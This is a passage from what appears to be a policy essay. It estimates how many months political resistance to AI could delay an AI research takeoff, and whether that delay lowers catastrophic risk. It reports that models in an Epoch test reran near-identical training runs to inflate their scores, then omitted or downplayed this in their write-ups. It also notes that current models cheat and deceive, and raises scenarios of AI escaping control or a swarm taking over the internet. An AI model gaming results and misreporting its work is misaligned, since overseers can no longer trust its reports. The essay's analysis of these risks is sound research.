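On the first point, he cites a measure by which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.26 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. But those figures predate AI systems that do much of the research, so they don't show what would happen to a lead during a takeoff. A small gap also supports the other side of the argument, because if China is only months behind, a one-year American pause could put China ahead.

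As evidence that good rules do little to hold back innovation, Abiri points to British financial firms that raised 15 percent more funding after testing products under a regulator's supervision, and to studies in which environmental rules encouraged innovation. He also mentions that China's rules delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, to show that Chinese developers are regulated too, but that example suggests that rules can slow development considerably. And if Abiri is right that good rules do little to hold back innovation, they won't delay AI much either. His evidence supports testing and disclosure far better than it supports a moratorium, which slows AI on purpose.

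His third objection is that a country gains no security by winning a race to build systems that it can't control or that its rivals will copy within months. This part of his case matters most for a takeoff, and it depends on how dangerous those systems would be.

Voters seem less swayed by the race than politicians are, as the Fox poll showed. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, who was in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Of the seven countries, the United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while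 the preference in China was too weak to distinguish from chance.

But Americans showed no clear preference for international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Interest in international rules was therefore lowest in the two countries whose publics would have to support a joint slowdown.

### What 33 parliaments talk about

Outside the United States, legislators have mostly discussed how to help AI spread at work. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US House, from January 2023 to April 2026. They narrowed these to 19,411 by searching for words related to AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that connected AI to work. The model also classified what each speaker wanted to do, without information about the speaker's party. It agreed with a human reader about whether a speech concerned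 AI and work in 97.8 percent of 538 speeches, and in 85.8 percent of a set of deliberately difficult cases.

| Response | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Investment and support for adoption | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation | 2.3% |

Even the 21.8 percent overstates interest in slowing AI, because the category covers everything from moratoriums to copyright. Protection for creative work and media made up 36.1 percent of that category. Safeguards against job losses made up 27.2 percent, which is only about 6 percent of all the responses that legislators mentioned.

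Proposals for compensation are even rarer in these parliaments. Most office workers have no union that could win them a deal like the Pacific dockworkers', so governments would have to pay them.

The main opposition comes from the radical left, which describes AI as a threat in about nine out of ten speeches that take a clear view. Radical-right parties, despite their support among workers exposed to automation, talk about AI much like conservatives do. Parties in government are somewhat more favorable to AI than parties in opposition. Chueri and Törnberg don't claim that taking office makes a party more favorable, but the pattern is a reason to doubt that Democrats would stay as strict on AI under a Democratic president.

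Speeches don't always lead to laws, and these were all given before the alarms of September 2026 and the midterms. The share of speeches that connected AI to work was small but growing fast, from about 0.2 percent in 2023 to almost 0.6 percent in early 2026.

### Powers and policies in Europe and China

The European Union already has powers that Democrats in Congress are still proposing. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, order a company to withdraw one from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. A developer that kept a model out of Europe would lose customers there, but it could still use the model for research in California.

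The EU has been retreating from regulating AI at work. Its AI Act treats software that helps hire or fire people as high-risk and requires human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules by up to 16 months, partly out of concern for European competitiveness.

China regulates the AI that the public can use and encourages nearly everything else. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments and adherence to "core socialist values". But regulators dropped a plan to license every service in advance, and the rules don't apply to models that a company keeps for research or internal use. Abiri quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who calls the approach "strategically lenient".

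The Chinese government also wants rapid adoption. A plan from August 2025 sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Under the plan, officials are also to assess the risk to employment and steer investment toward uses that create jobs. In December 2025 Beijing's labor authorities publicized a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company had unlawfully fired a worker after AI took over the job. Employers are supposed to offer retraining or another post before firing someone for that reason.

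Chinese workers have no independent unions to demand protection from AI layoffs, so it lasts only as long as the government finds it useful. Still, China limits some of these layoffs more strictly than most American states do, while leaving its developers free to train new models. Similar American protections for office workers wouldn't give China an obvious advantage in a takeoff.

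## How many months political delay could add to a takeoff

Political resistance can slow a takeoff only by depriving AI developers of money, compute, user data, or skilled staff, which they can't supply themselves. Workers and professions can mainly threaten the money, while residents can mainly threaten the compute. National governments can threaten all four, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has used that power to slow training.

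### Money, compute, data and people

Professional bans, union contracts and liability for AI's mistakes can all reduce the sales that pay for compute. But when Todd wrote, revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year at OpenAI and about tenfold a year at Anthropic. At those rates, either company could have lost half its sales and returned to its old revenue within months. Nothing suggests that limits on AI at work have cost any developer close to half its sales.

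Investors can react faster than customers because they act on expected profits. A law that would take two years to reduce sales can lower a company's share price as soon as it looks likely to pass. The sums at stake are large. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing for what could be the biggest initial public offering ever. But if companies settle their compute about two years ahead, as Leicht says, investors who lose confidence in 2027 will mostly reduce the compute available in 2029.

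Opponents can limit compute more directly, by denying a data center land, permits or power. A developer uses its chips to serve customers, train new models and do research, including experiments and the AI agents that help run them. When chips are short, the developer chooses which use to cut. Suppose it uses 60 percent of its chips to serve customers and 40 percent for training and research. If it loses a tenth of its chips, it can maintain all of its training and research by cutting the chips that serve customers by a sixth.

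Under the same numbers, resistance to the use of AI can speed up research for a while. If new laws cut customer demand by a third, 20 percent of the developer's chips would fall idle. Moving them to training and research would increase the chips available there by half, at least until the lost revenue reduced the developer's next chip order.

Outsiders know least about how much developers gain from usage data. When people correct a model or ask it to try again, they show the developer where it fails. Privacy laws, copyright suits and professional bans can reduce the supply of this data, but there are no public estimates of how much it adds to progress, so we can't convert the loss into months. Developers can also substitute for it by paying doctors and lawyers to write practice tasks and grade the answers, and computers can check many solutions in mathematics and programming. Keeping AI out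 of law firms might hold back its legal work without much effect on its AI research, because developers can observe that research in their own offices.

Visa rules and public hostility can reduce the supply of skilled people. In June, a Commerce Department order cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models. A similar order would badly hurt development if it kept a company's foreign researchers away from the models they work on. Researchers can also quit in protest, as Jacob Coxon did, though many would have to leave to slow a large company. A developer needs its researchers less if AI can do more of their work.

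### How much AI already speeds up AI research

If AI could improve its own software on chips already running, a company in the middle of a takeoff could manage for months without new customers, new data centers or new staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on how close AI is to doing this.

Starting in mid-August, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's employee surveys and its internal data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Chan and Huamani, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. The team's main public measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

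That score has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

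The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders largely cannot check the 80 percent figure. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even with full access.

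The acceleration may also have begun before the assessment did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how a company divides its compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Claude led about 26 percent of the research and development work that Anthropic measured in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while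 a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully on its own, but was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of it.

Anthropic got these figures by drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how employees carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was, so Anthropic's models were grading their own contribution.

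The 26 percent could understate the gain in speed. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one task after another, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. If research labor has sped up much more than that, most of the gain must come from tasks that people and Claude do together. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

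Working alone, models have done much worse. In October the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. The human method used for comparison, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, was too recent for either model to have seen.

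On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and after adjusting for that, Epoch credited it with 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A researcher would have to check all such work by hand, which uses up some of the time AI saves. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method during training, but they didn't fully solve the task either.

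These results are compatible with METR's. Epoch tested whether a model could carry one project from idea to result alone, while METR measured a company where people choose many of the ideas and AI does much of the rest. The Decoder reports a similar arrangement at OpenAI, whose researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol for everything from debugging training systems to running experiments. Epoch's test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye write that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. But for now, a developer that lost its best researchers couldn't simply replace them with AI.

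### When software progress feeds on itself

Whether AI research can keep accelerating on existing chips depends largely on one number, *r*. It measures how many times the efficiency of software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. In the simplest model,

*S* = *E*^*r*,

where *S* is software efficiency and *E* is all the research effort so far, both starting at 1. The model has diminishing returns, because every doubling of *S* takes more effort than the one before.

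When people do the research, effort grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, better software increases research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones. Each doubling of *S* then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one, so the doublings speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

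The table uses the low, central and high estimates of *r* from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, and the threshold value. It assumes the first doubling takes three months. Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the previous one | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 25 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 12 months |
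| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 7 months |

This version leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labor, human or AI, and *C* is the compute available for research. Doubling the labor without adding chips then increases effort by only 46 percent. If that formula replaces simple effort in the model above, AI on fixed chips accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

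The central estimate of *r*, 1.2, is well below that threshold, so progress would jump and then slow until more chips arrived. Under the high estimate, progress would still accelerate. But if the estimates of *r* already account for scarce experiments, raising the threshold counts the same obstacle twice.

Tadepalli's formula lets enough labor make up for any shortage of chips, but compute could be a harder limit. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to finish, even infinitely fast thinking can only double the pace. If scarce compute instead capped progress at five times today's rate, a takeoff that needed ten years of ordinary progress would still take at least two years, however good the AI researchers were.

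Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers such a cap plausible. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labor, more labor produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings persuaded him that the first step is much stronger than he had thought, but changed his view of the second only slightly. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the most extreme view of the bottleneck, that extra labor barely helps unless compute grows faster. But a doubling of the pace is too small to show whether progress would hit a cap at several times today's pace.

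Some algorithms may also work only in very large models. If so, AI researchers couldn't find or benefit from them until someone built the data centers to train models that large. Davidson concludes that an accelerating takeoff has become more likely but might still not happen.

The remaining dispute is about what Anthropic's recent progress required. Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Training compute has kept growing at about its old rate, so she calculates that software must be improving two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. If labor and compute for experiments matter equally, and only labor has accelerated, labor has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times.

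Cotra raises her estimate to a speed-up of about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. At that speed, it is as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's employees informally estimate their speed-up at about twelve, though people tend to misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

Tadepalli argues that compute for research probably increased too. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, because ideas are worth little until they are tested. If labor and chips rose together, two to three times as much of each would be enough to explain the acceleration. He calculates that AI would then account for less than half of it, instead of METR's 80 percent. He infers the increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives, and only the company's private figures could confirm it.

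The difference between Cotra's and Tadepalli's accounts matters considerably for political resistance. If Cotra is right, most of the progress has come from AI labor, and a county that refuses a data center restricts only chips, the less important input. Chips matter much more in Tadepalli's account, and he concludes that this strengthens the case for regulating research compute.

### A lasting cut in chips

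Suppose a developer's compute doubles every *d* months, and political resistance permanently removes a fraction *f* of it. The developer keeps growing at the same rate, but from a lower level. It reaches any given amount of compute late by

*d* × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*)) months.

If compute doubles every 12 months, a 30 percent cut in compute causes a delay of 6.2 months. A 10 percent cut causes a delay of 1.8 months, and a 50 percent cut causes a delay of one year. These delays shrink in proportion if compute doubles faster.

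The most important assumption is that compute growth continues at the old rate after a delay. If resistance lowered the rate itself, so that compute doubled every 15 months instead of 12, three doublings would take a developer 45 months instead of 36. The developer would be nine months late after three doublings and eighteen months late after six. A single moratorium is more likely to cause a fixed delay, while years of slow permits and expensive power could lower the growth rate.

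A six-month delay in chips may delay capability by less than six months. Suppose chips double every year and software efficiency triples. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows sixfold a year, doubling every 4.6 months. A 30 percent cut in chips sets the chip supply back 6.2 months, but it delays effective compute by only 2.4 months if software progress continues at the same pace. If the shortage slows software too, the delay is longer, up to 6.2 months.

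No restriction so far has come near a 30 percent cut. Resistance could cause a lasting cut that large only if it spread to many states at once, or if Congress passed something like the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium. Developers could still build abroad, and they would probably cut service to customers before they cut research.

### An eight-month freeze in Texas

The permit freeze Governor Abbott ordered in September is a more concrete case. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues considered what would happen if it lasted about eight months, until the end of the legislature's regular session.

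The following calculation uses SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2028, which is probably too high, and makes three assumptions:

- Texas contributes 30 percent of the 62.2 gigawatts due nationwide, or 18.7 gigawatts.
- The Texas data centers would have opened at an even rate during the year, and every one of them opens eight months late.
- Everything outside Texas stays on schedule.

The shortfall would be 12.4 gigawatts at the end of August 2028 and the same at the end of December. The whole country would be adding 5.2 gigawatts a month, so the shortfall equals 2.4 months of national construction. After December, the delayed Texas projects would gradually close the gap, and all of them would be open by the end of August 2029.

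SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add at least 117 gigawatts from 2026 through 2028, so the lost 12.4 gigawatts would be about a tenth of that construction. It would be a smaller share of all the computing capacity in use, which includes data centers that opened before 2026. The formula for a lasting cut gives a delay of 1.8 months for losing a tenth of compute, close to the 2.4 months estimated by counting construction.

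Both figures are upper bounds for this freeze. Texas was issuing permits again after eight weeks, and the same calculation with an eight-week delay gives 17 days. Even a longer freeze wouldn't delay every project by its full length, because some projects wouldn't need a permit during it, and Barkin and colleagues expected that others could absorb a short interruption within their schedules.

The shortage would also be limited to the United States, and the largest developers can use chips in several countries. Barkin and colleagues expect more than 50 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide in 2027, compared with 33.8 gigawatts in the 20 leading states.

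A new moratorium under Governor Hinojosa would be a separate delay. By the same reasoning, each month it held up every Texas project would set national construction back by at most about nine days. The delay could be longer if the moratorium lasted long enough for developers to cancel projects, or if officials then needed many more months to process the waiting applications.

### Later, slower or less visible

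Published forecasts of a takeoff's length range from months to many years. In last year's AI Futures forecast, a takeoff was more likely than not to last under three years. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from METR, mentions economic models in which AI compresses many years of progress into months.

Some estimates since METR's assessment are more extreme. Lifland and colleagues report that in a simple model of Davidson's, superintelligence arrives in around a year if software alone can sustain the acceleration. Cotra's simplest extrapolation gives less than a year. Both estimates count from November 2026, so they include the time before a takeoff starts as well as the takeoff itself. They also assume that the acceleration keeps compounding, which scarce compute might prevent.

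A six-month delay is large relative to a 12-month takeoff, while a 17-day delay is very small. Delays can also take effect at different times. The table gives the largest plausible effect of each restraint, assuming a 12-month takeoff that depends on research done on the developer's own chips.

| Restraint | If it takes effect before the takeoff | If it takes effect during the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
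| Lasting 30% cut in chips | Starts up to 6 months later | Lasts up to 17 months instead of 12 |
| All Texas projects for 2028 open 8 months late | Starts up to 2.4 months later | Lasts about 13 months |
| A third of customer demand disappears | May start sooner, or later once lost revenue reduces compute | May run faster for a time |
| Waits of 60 to 90 days before each of four new models can help build the next | Little change | Lasts up to 8 to 12 months longer |
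| Four months of testing before public release | Little change | Little change, but the public gets models four months later |

A cut in chips either delays the start of a takeoff or slows the takeoff itself. If a developer needs a certain number of chips to automate its research, the takeoff starts late but runs at normal speed. If better software is enough to start the takeoff, it starts on time but runs on fewer chips. With 30 percent fewer chips for both AI researchers and experiments, research runs at 70 percent of its normal speed, so a 12-month takeoff takes 17 months. If the cut affects only experiments, Tadepalli's formula gives about 14 months.

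These calculations apply to a feedback loop strong enough to run on a fixed number of chips. If the loop is weaker, progress soon depends on new data centers, and each month of political delay in building them can lengthen the takeoff by as much as a month. Opponents of data centers could therefore add the most time to takeoffs that would have been slow anyway.

The fight over 2028 may not affect when a takeoff starts, because the takeoff could begin before then. Lifland and colleagues adjusted their main model to match METR's estimate and got a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A shortage in late 2028 would come during such a takeoff or after it.

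Those dates are uncertain. In August, even the most aggressive version of the same model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as it now seems to be. A model that underestimated progress so badly over three months could also overestimate it. If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2030 instead, developers will need chips in data centers that nobody has started building, and permits refused in 2027 and 2028 could delay the start of the takeoff.

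Limits on use and release mostly affect the gap between unreleased and public models, and outsiders already have trouble seeing that gap. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Including the company's internal models makes continuing acceleration much harder to dismiss and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace.

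Suppose a developer normally releases a model two months after its staff start using it, and a new law adds four months of testing without restricting internal use. The public would then get each model six months after the staff do. Public releases would pause for four months when the law took effect, while the developer's research continued at full speed.

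## Why delay might lower catastrophic risk

A delay of a few months lowers catastrophic risk only if people do something useful with it, or if it leaves them in a better position to restrain AI later. Most people who oppose AI over jobs or electricity bills aren't trying to do either, so the case that they lower the risk depends on the side effects of their resistance.

### Clumsy obstruction can still work

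In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, people who feared extinction from AI mostly hoped to design a safe version of it, and few talked about slowing it down. Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that they had dismissed the idea too quickly, and gave several reasons to want even one extra year. Safety research would continue during that year, and relations between countries could improve. Public opinion can shift fast, as it did over COVID-19 in February 2020, and voters who change their minds may support further delay. A year also gives the world eight billion person-years, so the delay could help even if people used only a tiny part of that time well.

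Grace also answered the worry that ignorant regulators would write the wrong rules. She argued that someone who only wants to slow a broad field doesn't have to understand it, because a complicated activity is much easier to obstruct than to run. She listed many valuable technologies that caution has held back, including strep A vaccines. US regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

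Grace was writing about people who set out to slow AI, but her argument also applies to people who slow it by accident. Its weakness is that obstruction may not slow AI if it doesn't affect AI research. The trial ban stopped a step that every vaccine has to go through. A rule that keeps companies from replacing call-center workers with AI doesn't stop any step in AI research, and if AI developers lose customers because of it, they can use the freed chips for research. Grace tentatively expects that obstructing activities related to AI progress will slow AI progress overall. That is plausible for restrictions on data centers but much less so for workplace rules.

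### Why a month may be worth more near the end

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the aims they intend. In September, he wrote that slowing down for this purpose made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can observe a failure, try a remedy and check the result.

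AI can also do some of the safety research. Suppose it makes safety researchers about ten times faster, as Cotra estimates it has done for Anthropic's research staff. A month's delay would then give a team of 50 people the equivalent of 500 researcher-months of work, compared with 50 without AI.

But AI speeds up capabilities work too, so the extra month helps only if the delay slows capabilities more than safety. A chip shortage might not do that. A 30 percent cut in chips could stretch a 12-month takeoff to 17 months. But if AI also does the safety research on the same chips, that research would run at 70 percent of its normal speed, and AI would do about as much of it in 17 months as it would have done in 12 months without the shortage.

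People would still gain five months to read the results, argue about what they mean and stop a project that looks dangerous. That time could be the most valuable part of the delay, because the faster AI works, the harder it is for people to check what it does. The developer could also move more of its remaining chips to safety research. But safety research brings in little revenue, so a company short of chips might cut it instead.

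Grace raises a different objection, that it may be better to save the delay for later. If a developer can slow down only until its rivals catch up, it should do so when it can learn the most from its models, shortly before they become dangerous. Nobody can choose the timing of an accidental delay. If Texas refuses permits in 2027, developers will have fewer data centers in 2028, whether or not that is a good time to slow down. The delay is a bonus if it holds up all the leading developers equally, but if it holds up only the most careful one, that developer loses part of the lead it could have used to proceed more carefully.

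For delay to lower risk, developers also have to use the extra time to make their models safer. Amodei wants them to take longer to align and safeguard each model, and wants outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's to confirm that they have done so. If a developer just waits for its chips and then trains the model it had already planned, that model will arrive later with the same faults.

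Even a well-used delay might not prevent catastrophe. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. If the decisive evidence can only come from systems that are already too dangerous to build, more months with weaker ones won't supply it. But weaker systems reveal some faults in time to fix them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that by some point between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Delaying such a swarm by a few months would be valuable even if we still lacked the decisive evidence.

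### Time for laws and for layoffs

Lawmakers are slow. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its powers over general-purpose models took effect more than five years later.

As a result, a two-month delay that lets a law take effect before a takeoff starts is worth more than a six-month delay in which nothing passes. Hashim expects that within months the new Congress will pass a bill on testing the most powerful models. If a takeoff began in February 2027, the law would come too late for its start, but if it began in September, the law might come first.

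Congress could also waste the time gained by a delay, as it has much of the time since the warnings of 2023. World leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their words on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but said the situation required practical solutions.

The best argument for delay is that institutions may not get another chance to act. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, warn that governments may no longer be able to act once AI research starts to accelerate itself. They fear that AI could outpace society's ability to adapt, escape human control and weaken the checks on those in power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't always leave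 such challenges to future AI systems, and that some of the preparation has to start now.

Slower adoption also makes job losses easier to absorb. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, a tenth of whom retire or move to other work each year, and AI eliminates half the jobs. If that happens within one year, 10,000 people leave on their own and employers lay off the other 40,000. If the cuts are spread evenly over five years, employers lay off only about 10,000. Young people who had hoped to enter the occupation lose out either way.

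Layoffs could make a catastrophe more likely, though they aren't one in the sense used here. A government facing mass unemployment has less attention for anything else, and angry voters may accept a leader who promises order at the expense of checks on power. But sudden job losses could also bring about the restraint that safety advocates want. Leicht expects a pause on deployment if unemployment reaches 10 percent, and a rise spread over five years might never trigger one. Slower layoffs could therefore raise or lower catastrophic risk, which makes this a weaker argument than the one about safety research.

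### Dependence and "The Closing Window"

Governments that don't want to restrain AI today might want to later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines what could take that option away. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He considers a system in which governments ban training above a certain amount of compute, gather most AI chips in data centers they can monitor, and let other countries verify that they have done so. He describes 15 developments that could make such a system much more costly or impossible.

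One of the 15 is dependence. As AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible harms of restraining it grow. Investors also commit large sums on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving. Barnett rates dependence as difficult to reverse, the middle of his three grades, and thinks it would make the political influence of AI companies more harmful.

He doesn't discuss unions or licensing rules, but his argument suggests they could improve safety. If a hospital keeps its doctors and nurses, as California's AB 1979 and nurse ratios encourage, it can cope when the government shuts down a dangerous model. A hospital that has let them go can't rehire them in a week, so officials would hesitate to order the shutdown.

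One objection is that Barnett's own plan would let everyone keep using existing models, as long as these aren't dangerous in themselves. A hospital that relies on today's AI would lose nothing it already has if governments banned the training of more powerful models, so its dependence is a poor reason to oppose the ban.

Restricting training is enough only if governments act early. Once a developer has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, or help build one that could, governments also have to control its use. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of only a few can run it. Nobody has found a way to prove that a company has deleted every copy. Governments might by then have to restrict models that hospitals and armies use every day, and that dependence would make restrictions much harder to impose.

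Slower adoption could also weaken the demand for restraint. Barnett notes that job losses and misuse may turn the public against AI, but fewer people would suffer these harms if AI spread slowly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes scenarios in which people drift into dependence on AI without serious opposition, because he thinks they leave out the conflict and political organizing that new technologies provoke. If he is right, dependence is easier to resist than these scenarios suggest, and delaying it has less benefit.

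Delay can't stop researchers from finding ways to train the same model with fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and he considers this progress almost impossible to reverse. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years. At the fastest, it would take 28, few enough to hide in an office. So although keeping AI out of hospitals and law firms makes a future limit on training more politically acceptable, that limit becomes harder to enforce every year.

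### A smaller prize for winning the race

Developers often say they can't slow down because their rivals won't. Grace examines this with a simple game in which two developers each decide whether to build powerful AI. A developer that builds loses 1 unit. If either builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which they each lose 10. If there is no disaster, a developer that built alone takes 10 from the other. The table gives the average result for one developer.

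| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Developer builds | −1 | −6 |

Each developer does best by copying the other, so two developers that trust each other can both hold back. If the chance of disaster is smaller, the situation becomes an ordinary arms race, in which building is the better choice no matter what the rival does. With the same payoffs, this happens when the chance of disaster is below 45 percent.

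Political resistance could lead AI developers to hold back by making the prize for building smaller. At a 30 percent chance of disaster, building alone is worth 3 units on average, so both developers build. If workplace bans on AI cut the prize from 10 to 5, building alone is worth −0.5, and a developer that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. But a developer that puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent would build even for the smaller prize. These numbers are invented, as Grace says hers are.

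If limits on AI at work cut developers' revenue, the whole field would have less to spend on chips, and fewer companies could afford to train the next generation of models. Fewer companies would then have to agree to any slowdown. However, a company short of money might take more risks, such as cutting its safety staff or rushing out a model to reassure investors. The limits would also do less harm to a developer with other income, such as Google, or one with a government behind it. They haven't yet noticeably reduced any leading developer's revenue, so the benefit is still hypothetical.

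### From electricity bills to safety

Opponents of data centers might later support limits on the models trained in them. Grace thought that widespread concern could slow AI through many separate decisions about careers, company policy and local law. If different places adopted similar rules for their own reasons, the effect could resemble that of an international agreement. The hundreds of local construction bans passed in 2026 are a smaller-scale example.

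A legislator who has already angered the AI industry over electricity bills has less to lose by voting to require tests of its models. A coalition for AI safety rules could also be broader than one against data center construction, because more Republican voters support stricter regulation of AI than support limits on data centers.

A coalition that forms over electricity bills may dissolve when a developer offers to pay those bills. A well-funded company could meet most of Texas Governor-elect Hinojosa's demands and still train any AI model it wanted. The Democrats who campaigned against data centers will show in 2027 whether they also support limits on training.

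Critics also told Grace that a campaign against AI would make researchers see safety advocates as enemies. She replied that many researchers were worried themselves, citing a survey in which the median researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 percent. Her claim gained support in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development.

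### What supporters of a pause want

The employees asked for the ability to slow down, which is a weaker request than asking for a pause. Anthropic has taken a similar position. Scientific American quotes it as saying that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that society and alignment research can keep up.

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the basic argument for such measures, which is that in some realistic scenarios, alignment researchers need far more time than they will get by default, and AI will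 kill or disempower everyone if they don't get it.

Amodei has argued against a pause, although BNN Bloomberg's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), a Reuters report, said that he and two other heads of leading AI companies, Altman and Musk, had called for one in September 2026. He wrote in his essay that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

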